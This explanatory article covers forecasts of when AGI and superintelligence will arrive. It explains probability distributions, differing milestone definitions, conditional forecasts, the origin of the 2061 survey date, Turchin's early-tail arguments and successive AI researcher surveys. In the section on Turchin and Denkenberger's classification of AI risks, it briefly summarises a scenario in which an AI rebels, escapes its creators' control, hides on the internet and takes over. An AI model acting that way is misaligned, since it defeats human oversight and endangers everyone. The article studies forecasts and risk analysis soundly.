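# Forecasts of when AGI and superintelligence will arrive

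## What a forecast of AGI's arrival states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that goes well beyond them. Neither term has an agreed test, but researchers, forecasting panels, modellers and the heads of AI companies all publish estimates of when one or the other will arrive, which people in the field call timelines. As early as 1999, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029, and a 2024 review by the research group Convergence Analysis found that he still held to that date. Most other forecasters have changed their estimates considerably, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that expert forecasts have shifted over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term.

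A forecast of AGI's arrival is a probability distribution. It gives the chance that a stated event will have happened by 2027, by 2028, and so on, as far ahead as the forecaster chooses. Newspapers usually print only a single year, which leaves out what the event is and how widely the probability is spread. Some of the public confusion over timelines comes from comparing years that refer to different events or to different levels of probability.

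### Reading years off a distribution

Take an invented forecaster who thinks that AGI, on some fixed definition, will arrive in one of eight years, and who divides 100% among them. (A real forecast would cover the years in between as well, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
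| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| 2035 | 15% | 65% |
| 2040 | 15% | 80% |
| 2050 | 10% | 90% |
| 2100 | 10% | 100% |

The 10% year is the first year in which the last column reaches 10%, which is 2027. The column reaches 50% in 2030 and 90% in 2050. This forecaster could truthfully tell a journalist either that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030 or that it has a one in ten chance of arriving after 2050.

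Few people have a complete probability curve in mind, so surveyors ask for a few points on it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes the procedure for the best-known survey of AI researchers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's pairs, then combines the curves into one. Both the fitting and the combining require judgement. The resulting 50% year comes from the combined curve and may not match any respondent's own 50% year.

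### Most likely year, median and mean

The invented forecaster's most likely year (the mode) is 2028, because no other single year gets as much as 20%. Her median date, the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, is 2030. Her mean, the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, is about 2040.

The mean, the median and the most likely year are all correct summaries of her beliefs. They differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could arrive very late, and even a small chance of that can make the mean much later. If her last 10% moved from 2100 to 2200, the mean would rise by ten years, to about 2050, while the median and the most likely year would stay the same. If she gave any probability to "never", she could not calculate a mean, which is a good reason to quote medians.

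The most likely year can still be quite unlikely. Our forecaster thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2028 than in any other year, but gives 2028 only a one-in-five chance.

The best-known timeline of recent years is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI agents that write software speed up AI research so much during 2027 that superintelligence follows by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explained on publication that the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 in the title partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been a nuisance. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a prediction that these events would happen in 2027. The other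 members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and the same co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Eli Lifland, another co-author, similarly said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the dates matched Kokotajlo's median when drafting began and that by publication the team regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

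The mix-up led to misreporting a few months later, when the group released a new model with later dates and several newspapers reported that the group had backed down from 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings. They also attributed the result to Kokotajlo, although the settings were Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI did become later by between two and three years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

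### Which event the date belongs to

Forecasters have given dates for at least seven different milestones, listed below roughly from least to most demanding.

An automated coder has to master only programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI whose coding help the leading AI company would keep if it had to give up either that help or its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher also has to do the rest of the laboratory's work, including choosing what to try. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Either milestone could arrive while AI was still poor at law or plumbing.

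Transformative AI is harder to rank because it is defined by its effect on the economy and society, which must be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. An AI that did only science might have an effect that large. Convergence Analysis counts a system as transformative once it is capable of causing such a change, so a system could qualify while still in a laboratory, though society would change only as people used it widely. The group regards the arrival of AGI, or of anything stronger, as a sign that transformative AI is already here or very near.

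Almost every forecast defines AGI differently. The strictest definition in current use is probably the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with accurate records on short-range questions. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has no cost condition but compares the system with top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The public forecasting site Metaculus has four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation,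 finds the Metaculus definition too strict because robots lag behind other AI, and too lax because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. An October 2026 poll of 103 researchers used one of the loosest definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed. The poll is too small to rely on, but the stricter definitions would very probably have produced a lower figure.

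High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also covers physical work. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey that Adamczewski analysed, defines it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

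The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". No definition on the list sets a higher bar for mental work. But this one has no requirement about physical work such as bricklaying, or about price, so superintelligence could in principle arrive before HLMI.

One person can consistently forecast widely separated dates for different milestones. Someone might expect an automated coder in 2028, AGI in 2035 and HLMI in 2060 because she thinks that programming is unusually easy to automate and that robotics is unusually hard. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast was 2030 for a superhuman coder (somewhat stronger than an automated coder) and 2031 for AGI. The only logical constraint is that if reaching milestone B means milestone A has also been reached, B can't be more probable than A by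 any given year, so B's median can't be earlier than A's.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The AI Impacts survey appears to break this constraint. In its latest round, from December 2024, the researchers' combined answers put HLMI at 2042 and FAOL at 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But the survey question is about machines that "could be built", and Convergence Analysis points out that the survey's instructions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.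 Convergence Analysis suspects that respondents may still have taken "automation" to mean actual use. The reason for the gap remains unsettled, so readers should be wary of treating either date as the researchers' considered view.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many published dates hold only on a condition, which tends to drop out when other people quote them.

The Forecasting Research Institute put two questions to its panel. How likely is it that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists? And if that happens, in which year? The median expert answered 80% to the first and 2050 to the second. It would be a mistake to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. The chance of arrival by 2050 is the chance of arrival at all before 2100, multiplied by the chance that it comes by 2050 *given* that it comes before 2100:

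0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The experts' other answers allow an estimate of when the unconditional probability reaches 50%. They gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 if AGI arrives at all, and 0.80 × 0.75 is 60%. The unconditional probability therefore rises from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065, and a straight line between them crosses 50% at about 2057, seven years after the conditional date of 2050. This estimate is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate questions, and the panelists who thought AGI most likely may also have been the ones who expected it soonest.

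Forecasts can also be conditional on nobody slowing the work down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports an earlier AI Impacts round, gives its HLMI forecast on the condition that "science continues undisrupted". The AI Futures Project was unclear about this for a long time. Its supplementary materials implied that the authors had allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but some of the authors were assuming there would be none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* resolved this in August 2026 by specifying that the project's forecasts would from then on be for a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

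Readers who think a slowdown is possible have to adjust any forecast that assumes development continues at full speed. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at full speed, a 30% chance that governments or companies slow development, and only a 10% chance of arrival by then if they do. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. She thinks the event is more likely than not at full speed but less likely than not overall, and a headline could report either view.

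### Where the dates come from, and where they stand

The simplest method is to ask AI researchers, practised forecasters or users of a prediction site for a date and combine their answers. Base-rate methods take how often comparable research efforts have succeeded per year of trying and apply that rate to AI. Compute-based models estimate how much computing power would be enough to train the AI in question, and then when developers will be able to afford it. Another method extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Models of automated research add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

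In practice, forecasters mix these methods. In January 2026, Lifland adjusted the output of his group's model by hand. He set his median for the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AGI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model left out some things that would speed up the later stages.

The table gives some of the most recent dates.

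| Who, and when they answered | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | AGI, including robotic abilities | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI on the 90th-percentile definition, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
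| AI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | FAOL | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |

The rows concern different events under different conditions, so the 71-year gap between the top and bottom rows doesn't measure how far the forecasters disagree. They also answered at different times. The researchers' answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The top row is very new. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, its most bullish author, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

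He changed his mind because of a 5 November report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast unsurprising, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders mostly cannot judge how convincing it is. Some commentators who take the report seriously still do not accept the AI Futures Project's conclusion. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

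## Where the 2061 date comes from

The year 2061 is often wrongly attributed as a forecast to Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, and David Denkenberger, of Tennessee State University. It also isn't a date for superintelligence.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, published online in *AI & Society* in May 2018, sorts several dozen ways in which AI might cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. Its categories depend largely on how powerful the AI is, so Turchin and Denkenberger needed a rough timeline of AI development. For this they "accept the results" of a recent survey of machine-learning researchers, and they say that predicting the exact timing of each risk is "beyond the scope of this paper".

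### What the article attaches to the date

The calendar runs from narrow AI, which already existed, through "young AI", slightly above the human level, to "mature AI". Young AI begins with what Turchin and Denkenberger call seed AI, a system in the earliest stages of improving itself, probably with help from its creators. They cite the survey's 50% probability of human-level AI by 2061 and write that seed AI is probably near the human level. In the stages that follow, the AI rebels against its creators, escapes their control and hides on the internet until it is strong enough to take over. Turchin and Denkenberger think all this might take weeks to years.

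The article's main table lists 2100 beside mature AI, the stage that starts once a single system has taken over the Earth. The only other time in the table is "now", beside narrow AI, so 2061 does not appear there.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. If seed AI has a median date of 2061 and takeover follows within weeks or years, the median for takeover should be around the 2060s. The table doesn't explain the extra decades. The researchers in the survey did expect a slow sequence. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 50% within thirty years. Turchin and Denkenberger combined the respondents' date for human-level AI with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's much faster account of what happens next.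 Anyone who reads 2061 as a date for superintelligence is therefore relying on the speed Yudkowsky predicts as well as the survey's date.

The survey asked about HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at every task, but Turchin and Denkenberger call this "human-level AI", which sounds easier to achieve and probably is. A machine that only matched people at most work would fall short of HLMI, so someone who trusts the survey should expect human-level AI, and with it seed AI, somewhat before 2061.

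### From 352 replies to one year

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the survey and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Only 352 of them (21%) replied. People with strong views about AI might have been more likely to reply, so the team kept the subject out of the invitation and later compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. The respondents had fewer citations on average and about two and a half fewer years in the field. This probably had little effect on the HLMI date, because neither citations nor seniority predicted the date a respondent gave. The comparison could not detect differences in opinion between the two groups.

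Grace and colleagues asked the HLMI question in two ways, each to a random half of the people who got it. One half gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years, where the 40 was a typing error for 50. AI Impacts (2022) used 10, 20 and 40 again when it reran the survey that year. It also included the usual condition that science continues undisrupted, which very likely applies to the 2061 date too.

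A respondent with consistent beliefs would give the same curve either way, but the answers were far apart, as these medians from AI Impacts show.

| How the question was put | Median answers |
|---|---|
| How many years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance? | 15, 40 and 100 years |
| What chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 1%, 10% and 30% |

The typical person in one group, then, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within forty years, while the typical person in the other gave it a 30% chance. Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence on which wording produces better forecasts, so they averaged over the two. This was reasonable, but it means that the 2061 date depends partly on how the questions were worded, and using only one wording would have produced a different date.

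To join up each person's three points, the team used a gamma curve, which gives no probability to the past and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve: its shape and its scale, which sets how far it stretches out in time. For each respondent, the team chose the pair that minimized the squared distances between the curve and her three points. The curve seldom fits all three exactly. For someone who gave the median answers of 15, 40 and 100 years, a gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 24.5 years gives probabilities of about 13%, 49% and 91%, where she said 10%, 50% and 90%. The method represents a respondent who thinks HLMI might never arrive less accurately, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%.

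Grace and colleagues then took the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. Counting from 2016, the averaged curve reaches 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

### Averaging curves with three respondents

The mean of many curves behaves differently from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose that only three people had replied, and that their fitted curves gave these chances of HLMI:

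| By the end of | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2036 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 2046 | 70% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 2056 | 80% | 50% | 2% | 44% |
| 2066 | 85% | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| 2116 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 80% |

Their median dates are 2036, 2056 and 2116, so the median of those medians is Ben's, 2056. The averaged curve doesn't reach 50% until 2066, because Carla still gives HLMI almost no chance in the 2050s. If she had named 2060 instead of 2116, the median of the medians would still be 2056, but the averaged curve would reach 50% before 2056.

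At the early end, averaging has the opposite effect. The average forecast reaches 10% in 2026, ten years before Ben's does, and all of that 10% comes from Ana's forecast.

The real survey has the same pattern. The plain median for an even chance was 40 years, against 45 for the averaged curve, and the plain median for a 10% chance was 15 years, against nine. Some of the difference comes from the wording, since the averaged curve includes both groups and the plain medians include only one. AI Impacts reports the 40-year median as 2057, apparently counting from 2017, so both 2057 and 2061 are reported as the survey's forecast. A separate 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, also found a median of 2061 among AI experts.

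The 2061 date averages forecasts that varied widely. When Grace and colleagues averaged the curves by region, the curve for people who had been undergraduates in Asia reached 50% after 30 years (2046), while the curve for those from North America reached it after 74 years (2090). The survey's figure for the full automation of labour was later still, at 122 years. In later rounds of the survey, the HLMI date has moved earlier, most recently to 2042.

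### The claim about 10 per cent of researchers

Turchin and Denkenberger take a second figure from the survey, writing that around 10 per cent of researchers expected human-level AI "as early as 2023". They get both the year and the figure's meaning wrong.

The year should be 2025, nine years after 2016. Turchin's own later reading of the survey graph leads to the same year. He puts the probability at 6.25% before 2022 and 12.5% before 2027, rising by 1.25 points a year, so it reaches 10% at 2025.

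The error of meaning matters more. An average probability of 10% does not mean that 10% of researchers expect HLMI by that date. In the three-person example, the average reaches 10% in 2026, yet none of the three thinks HLMI by then is more likely than not. Even Ana gives it only 30%. If one person in ten were certain of HLMI by then and the other nine gave it no chance, the average would also be 10%, and 10% of that group would expect it, so the average alone can't distinguish the two cases.

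The plain medians better reflect what respondents thought. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within ten years, at least half said 1% or less. So the typical researcher in that group saw almost no chance of HLMI by 2026, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled the average up. The published averages don't show how large that minority was or how many of its members went above 50%.

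### Turchin's case for the early tail

Turchin's own view about timing has little to do with 2061. His *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2019, argues that a median is the wrong number for anyone worried about catastrophe. An engineer responsible for a bridge asks how soon it could collapse, not when it has a 50% chance of having collapsed. If people prepare for AI by its median date, Turchin reasons, then in half of all cases AI arrives before they are ready, and if unaligned superintelligence is deadly, they die in those cases.

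He also changes the event being forecast to "dangerous AI", meaning any AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe. It could be a system that acts independently in the world, one that improves itself, or one that only helps people design weapons such as engineered viruses. Some of these could arrive well before HLMI, so even an accurate HLMI date would be too late for his purpose.

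This is right as a point about planning. If defences take ten years to build and there is a 10% chance of needing them within nine, it would be foolish to wait because the median is 45 years off. But "the earliest possible date" cannot be taken literally, since Turchin calculates that, at 1.25 percentage points a year, the chance of AGI arriving tomorrow is about 0.003%. He therefore needs a cut-off and proposes a cumulative probability of 5%. His revised version, *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021), uses the first 10% of the distribution in its summary and keeps the 5% in the main text. Neither figure follows from the bridge example. The right cut-off depends on how much early preparation costs and how much good it does, both of which are disputed for AI.

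The early tail is also the least trustworthy part of the survey. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were never asked about any year before 2026, so their share of the 5% that Turchin finds around 2021 or 2022 comes from the shape of the gamma curve. Turchin says that dismissing the tail as noise would be arbitrary and that taking it at face value is more prudent.

Turchin does not rely on the survey alone. He lists five lines of evidence that, in his view, all suggest dangerous AI is possible before 2030. The table compares them with the dates in the earlier version.

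| Line of evidence | 2019 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power compared with the brain | Enough already in 2017 | Enough in the 2020s |
| Trends in neural networks | 2022 | About 2025 |
| Surveys of experts | 2021 | About 10% before 2030 |
| Curves of accelerating history | 2025 | 2025 to 2030 |
| Observer selection | About 2025 | About 2030 |

Turchin admitted in 2021 that some of his earliest dates, 2021 and 2022, had turned out wrong. He stressed that an earliest date marks only the first few per cent of a distribution and is not a prediction of when AI will arrive. So it would be equally wrong to say that Turchin predicted AGI by 2030 or that he predicted it for 2061.

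The agreement between the five lines is probably worth less than it appears, and arithmetic can settle much of the question.

The computing-power line does not produce a date. Estimates of the brain's speed run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, and Turchin takes 10¹⁶ as a cautious low figure, which the Summit supercomputer had already passed. He concludes that algorithms are now the main limit, and hardware trends can't show when those will be good enough. The date from the neural-network line depends on which networks one follows. At the rate language models were growing, they would reach 100 trillion connections, the low end of estimates for the brain, by 2024. In the same article, the slower growth of image-recognition networks gives a date in the mid-2030s.

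The way the history curves are calculated tends to give near dates. In one that Turchin takes from Panov, each gap between technological revolutions is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. The last two revolutions in the original data are 1830 and 1950, 120 years apart. All the later gaps add up to 120 ÷ (2.67 − 1), or about 72 years, so the curve reaches its end point, where infinitely many revolutions should have taken place, in about 2022. Turchin also tries 1991 and 2012 as the latest revolutions. The last gap is then 21 years, the remaining gaps add up to 12.6 years, and the end point moves to 2024.6. The time from the latest revolution to the end point is always about 60% of the last gap, so picking two recent events as revolutions gives a near date. Even a sound curve would not necessarily end in AI. Korotayev, whose work on these curves Turchin cites, thinks they mark the start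 of a global slowdown.

### The observer-selection argument

The last line of evidence uses no facts about AI except when research began. It rests on a formula by the physicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose that you come upon a process at a random moment between its beginning and its end. There is then a 50% chance that you are in its second half, in which case the time left is shorter than the time already gone. More generally, the chance that the time left is less than *x* times the time gone is

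*x* / (1 + *x*).

Turchin dates the start of AI research to 1951. By 2018 it had lasted 67 years, so with *x* = 1 there is a 50% chance of AI within another 67 years, by 2085. He also notes that the number of AI researchers had recently grown tenfold. If ten times as many people are ten times as likely to find the missing idea in a given year, the wait shrinks to about seven years, and the date becomes 2025.

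Even if the number of researchers did grow tenfold, the correction shortens the wait slightly too much. Suppose that the number was flat until 2007 and then grew steadily to ten times as many by 2017. The field would have done 56 years of work before the growth and, at the old rate, the equivalent of about 39 more during it. Doing another 95 years' worth at the new rate would take nine and a half years, not seven. Turchin also concedes that new ideas bring diminishing returns, which would lengthen the wait further.

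A more serious problem is that 2085 and 2025 are both 50% dates, and Turchin's main argument is that 50% dates are the wrong ones to use. By that standard, the formula should give a 10% date, for which *x* is 1/9. The uncorrected version then gives 67 ÷ 9, or about seven years, which leads to 2025 even without the correction. The corrected version gives about nine months. The uncorrected formula's 90% date is 603 years away, in 2621, so its distribution is wide enough to be compatible with almost any opinion about AI.

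The formula's 50% date depends on the year in which it is used. In 1970 it would have given 1989, and in 1990 it would have given 2029. In 2026 it gives 2101. Each year that passes without AI arriving makes the date two years later. The choice of starting point matters just as much, and the formula doesn't determine which one is correct. Turchin elsewhere dates the deep-learning revolution to 2012. If the relevant research began then, the 50% date as seen from 2018 is 2024 instead of 2085.

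In 2021 Turchin added a version based on counting people instead of years. Until the 1990s, hardly anyone used their own place in history to predict when AI would come, and he estimates that interest in this method doubles every five to ten years. If it keeps doubling until AI arrives, half of everyone who ever uses the method will do so within the last doubling period. A typical user should therefore expect AI in five to ten years, or around 2030.

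This version always puts AI the same number of years away, so in 2000 it would have predicted a date between 2005 and 2010. Such early failures do not refute the argument, because few people were asking in 2000, and if the doubling does end with AI, half of all askers will turn out to have been right. They do show how much the argument depends on the assumption that AI is what ends the doubling. Turchin allows that some other catastrophe might end it. People might also lose interest in this kind of reasoning, in which case the typical asker would learn only about its popularity, not about AI.

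Turchin rightly calls the argument speculation. Treating oneself as a random observer makes sense for someone who knows nothing else about where the process stands. Someone who has seen the evidence on hardware, neural networks and expert opinion knows more than that, and so has little reason to count the observer argument as a fifth line of evidence.

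## Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Since 2012, six large surveys, including the 2016 one that produced the 2061 date, have asked AI researchers when machines will match or beat people at nearly everything. AI Impacts ran four of them.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the earliest of these surveys in 2012 and 2013 and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote to 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) replied. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that superintelligence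 would follow within thirty years of such a machine.

The 2040 date depends heavily on attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 replies. Their median was 2040, while the other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. Most people who attend a conference on AGI already believe it is coming, so Müller and Bostrom's choice of whom to invite probably moved their result several years earlier.

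For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same population that AI Impacts had surveyed in 2016, researchers who published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. In late 2019, 524 of them took part, a response rate of 17%. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do all or almost all tasks that humans can do.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, using the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) each time. The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences. In 2023 the group invited about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and roughly one in seven replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives their combined forecast as a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

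*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, is the primary paper for the newest round. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The group then removed nearly a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. AI Impacts describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents it lists for its own survey of the year before.

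| Survey, and when people answered | Whom it invited | Replies | 50% date for human-level AI or HLMI | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Conference participants, a national AI association, highly cited authors | 170 (31%) | 2040 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 (17%) | 2060 | – |
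| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | 2059 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (about 14%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 counted | 2042 | 2098 |

(Some accounts give 2060 for the 2022 round. The difference is probably one of rounding.)

The surveys in the first and last rows asked different questions and combined the answers differently, so comparing them doesn't show that researchers have returned to their earlier view. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions at the level of a typical person, while AI Impacts asks about every task. Someone who expected the first in 2040 would surely have expected the second later. Müller and Bostrom also reported plain medians, whereas AI Impacts averages everyone's probability curves.

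The 2042 date is the newest in the series, but everyone in the last row answered in December 2024, before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed, so it does not show what researchers think now. The October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews ran using the loose definition of AGI, is newer. According to Playtech, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it within three to five years. The middle respondent expected it in about 2029. Because this poll used an easier definition and a tiny sample, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 2029 and 2042 comes from what researchers have seen since 2024.

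### How much is a change of mind

In 2016 researchers put HLMI 45 years away, in 2061. In December 2024 they put it 18 years away, in 2042. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier, by two years between 2016 and 2022, twelve between 2022 and 2023, and five between 2023 and 2024.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers from the same two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from the same six venues in 2023 and 2024. A change of venues therefore cannot explain seven years of the 19-year shift in the forecasts. The other twelve came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the venues changed, so the new venues may account for some of that movement. This weakens the twelve-year shift as evidence that researchers have changed their minds, although it is the shift people usually cite.

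AI researchers probably did revise their forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, and the events of the following year likely changed some researchers' forecasts. The date also kept moving in the next survey, when the venues stayed the same. However, the published totals are not enough to determine how much of the twelve-year shift came from revised forecasts and how much came from the change in venues.

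Repeated surveys of the same venues also don't necessarily reach the same people, and the only direct evidence of how individual researchers' forecasts changed is from before ChatGPT. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote again to people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few of them replied that the change was not statistically significant. Opinions on AI safety changed more in those years. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which covers other questions from the 2019 survey, found that 68% of respondents favoured giving AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in 2016. Some of that rise may be due to the 2019 questionnaire's broad description of safety.

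A change in the sample has probably hidden part of the trend. AI Impacts recruits people through their publications, and Portfolio reports that the group thinks staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. These staff may well expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. If the same divide applies to dates for HLMI, the surveys have been losing some of the respondents who expect it soonest, and opinion across the field has moved by more than the table shows. But 25 interviews on a related question are weak evidence for this.

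### Every task, or every occupation

The last column of the table is the most troubling because full automation of labour (FAOL) should, as explained earlier, arrive no later than HLMI, yet respondents expect it decades later. In 2016 the forecasts were 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for FAOL, a gap of 77 years. The gap was 105 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest round.

The averaging of curves did not create this gap. In 2016 the plain medians, all from people whom the team had asked for years and not for probabilities, differed almost as much:

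| Chance of arrival | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 years | 50 years |
| 50% | 40 years | 100 years |
| 90% | 100 years | 200 years |

The typical respondent thought the chance would reach 10% in 50 years when asked about occupations, but would be above 50% by then when asked about tasks.

AI Impacts asks some participants the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, so no respondent has to compare the two dates and notice that they conflict. Participants are assigned at random, so a gap this large in samples of hundreds can't be explained by one group happening to be more conservative.

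*Thousands of AI Authors* says the cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is unknown, but mentions two differences in the questionnaire besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. In the 2023 round, the HLMI forecast reached 50% in 2047. The FAOL forecast reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so it was probably between 15% and 20% in 2047. For disruption alone to bring 50% down to 20%, respondents would have to see a roughly 60% chance that something seriously disrupts science within 24 years, which few AI researchers can believe.

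The other difference is more promising. Before respondents reach the FAOL question, they give dates for several occupations. In 2016 these included truck driver, surgeon, AI researcher and an occupation that the respondent expected to be among the last automated. Respondents have therefore just spent some minutes on the hardest case they could think of when they are asked about "all occupations". Those asked about "every task" have had no such preparation and may picture an ordinary task.

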